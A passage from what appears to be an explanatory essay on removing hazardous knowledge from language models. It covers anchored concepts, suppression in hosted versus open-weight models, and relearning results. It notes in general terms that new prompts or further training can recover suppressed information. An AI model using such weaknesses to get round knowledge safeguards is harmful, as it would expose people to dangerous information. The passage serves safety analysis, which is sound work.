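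Nobody has yet shown that anchoring works in a language model. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a later account of the method, asks whether a transformer would bypass the reserved place through the residual stream, or through attention to other tokens that mention the concept. Hazardous knowledge raises a further problem because a subject such as virology is a large collection of facts, not a single property like red. If training anchored only the signal that marks the topic, deleting that signal would leave the facts elsewhere in the weights, as in the example with the thousand neurons.

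### Hosted models and open weights

Suppression may be enough when people can use a model only through its developer's service, where they see its outputs but can't change its weights. Li and colleagues designed their method for this case. The developer can monitor requests, block dangerous answers and replace an edit that fails. It can also give approved researchers access to the original model, so that virologists and security teams don't lose knowledge they need.

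Deeb and Roger agree that safety may require only that information is hard enough to reach. But they add that this is difficult to measure, because a new prompt may extract information that every known prompt failed to. An edit can also stop working if a service lets customers train their own versions of the model, so Li and colleagues suggest unlearning after that training and before the model goes into use.

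Suppression is a weak barrier against anyone who holds the weights, because they can train the model without oversight and the developer can't recall the copies. A projection may still stop people who use a downloaded model as it is, but the relearning results give no reason to expect it to stop someone willing to train the model. The evidence for data filtering is stronger, but only against people who can't supply the missing facts themselves.
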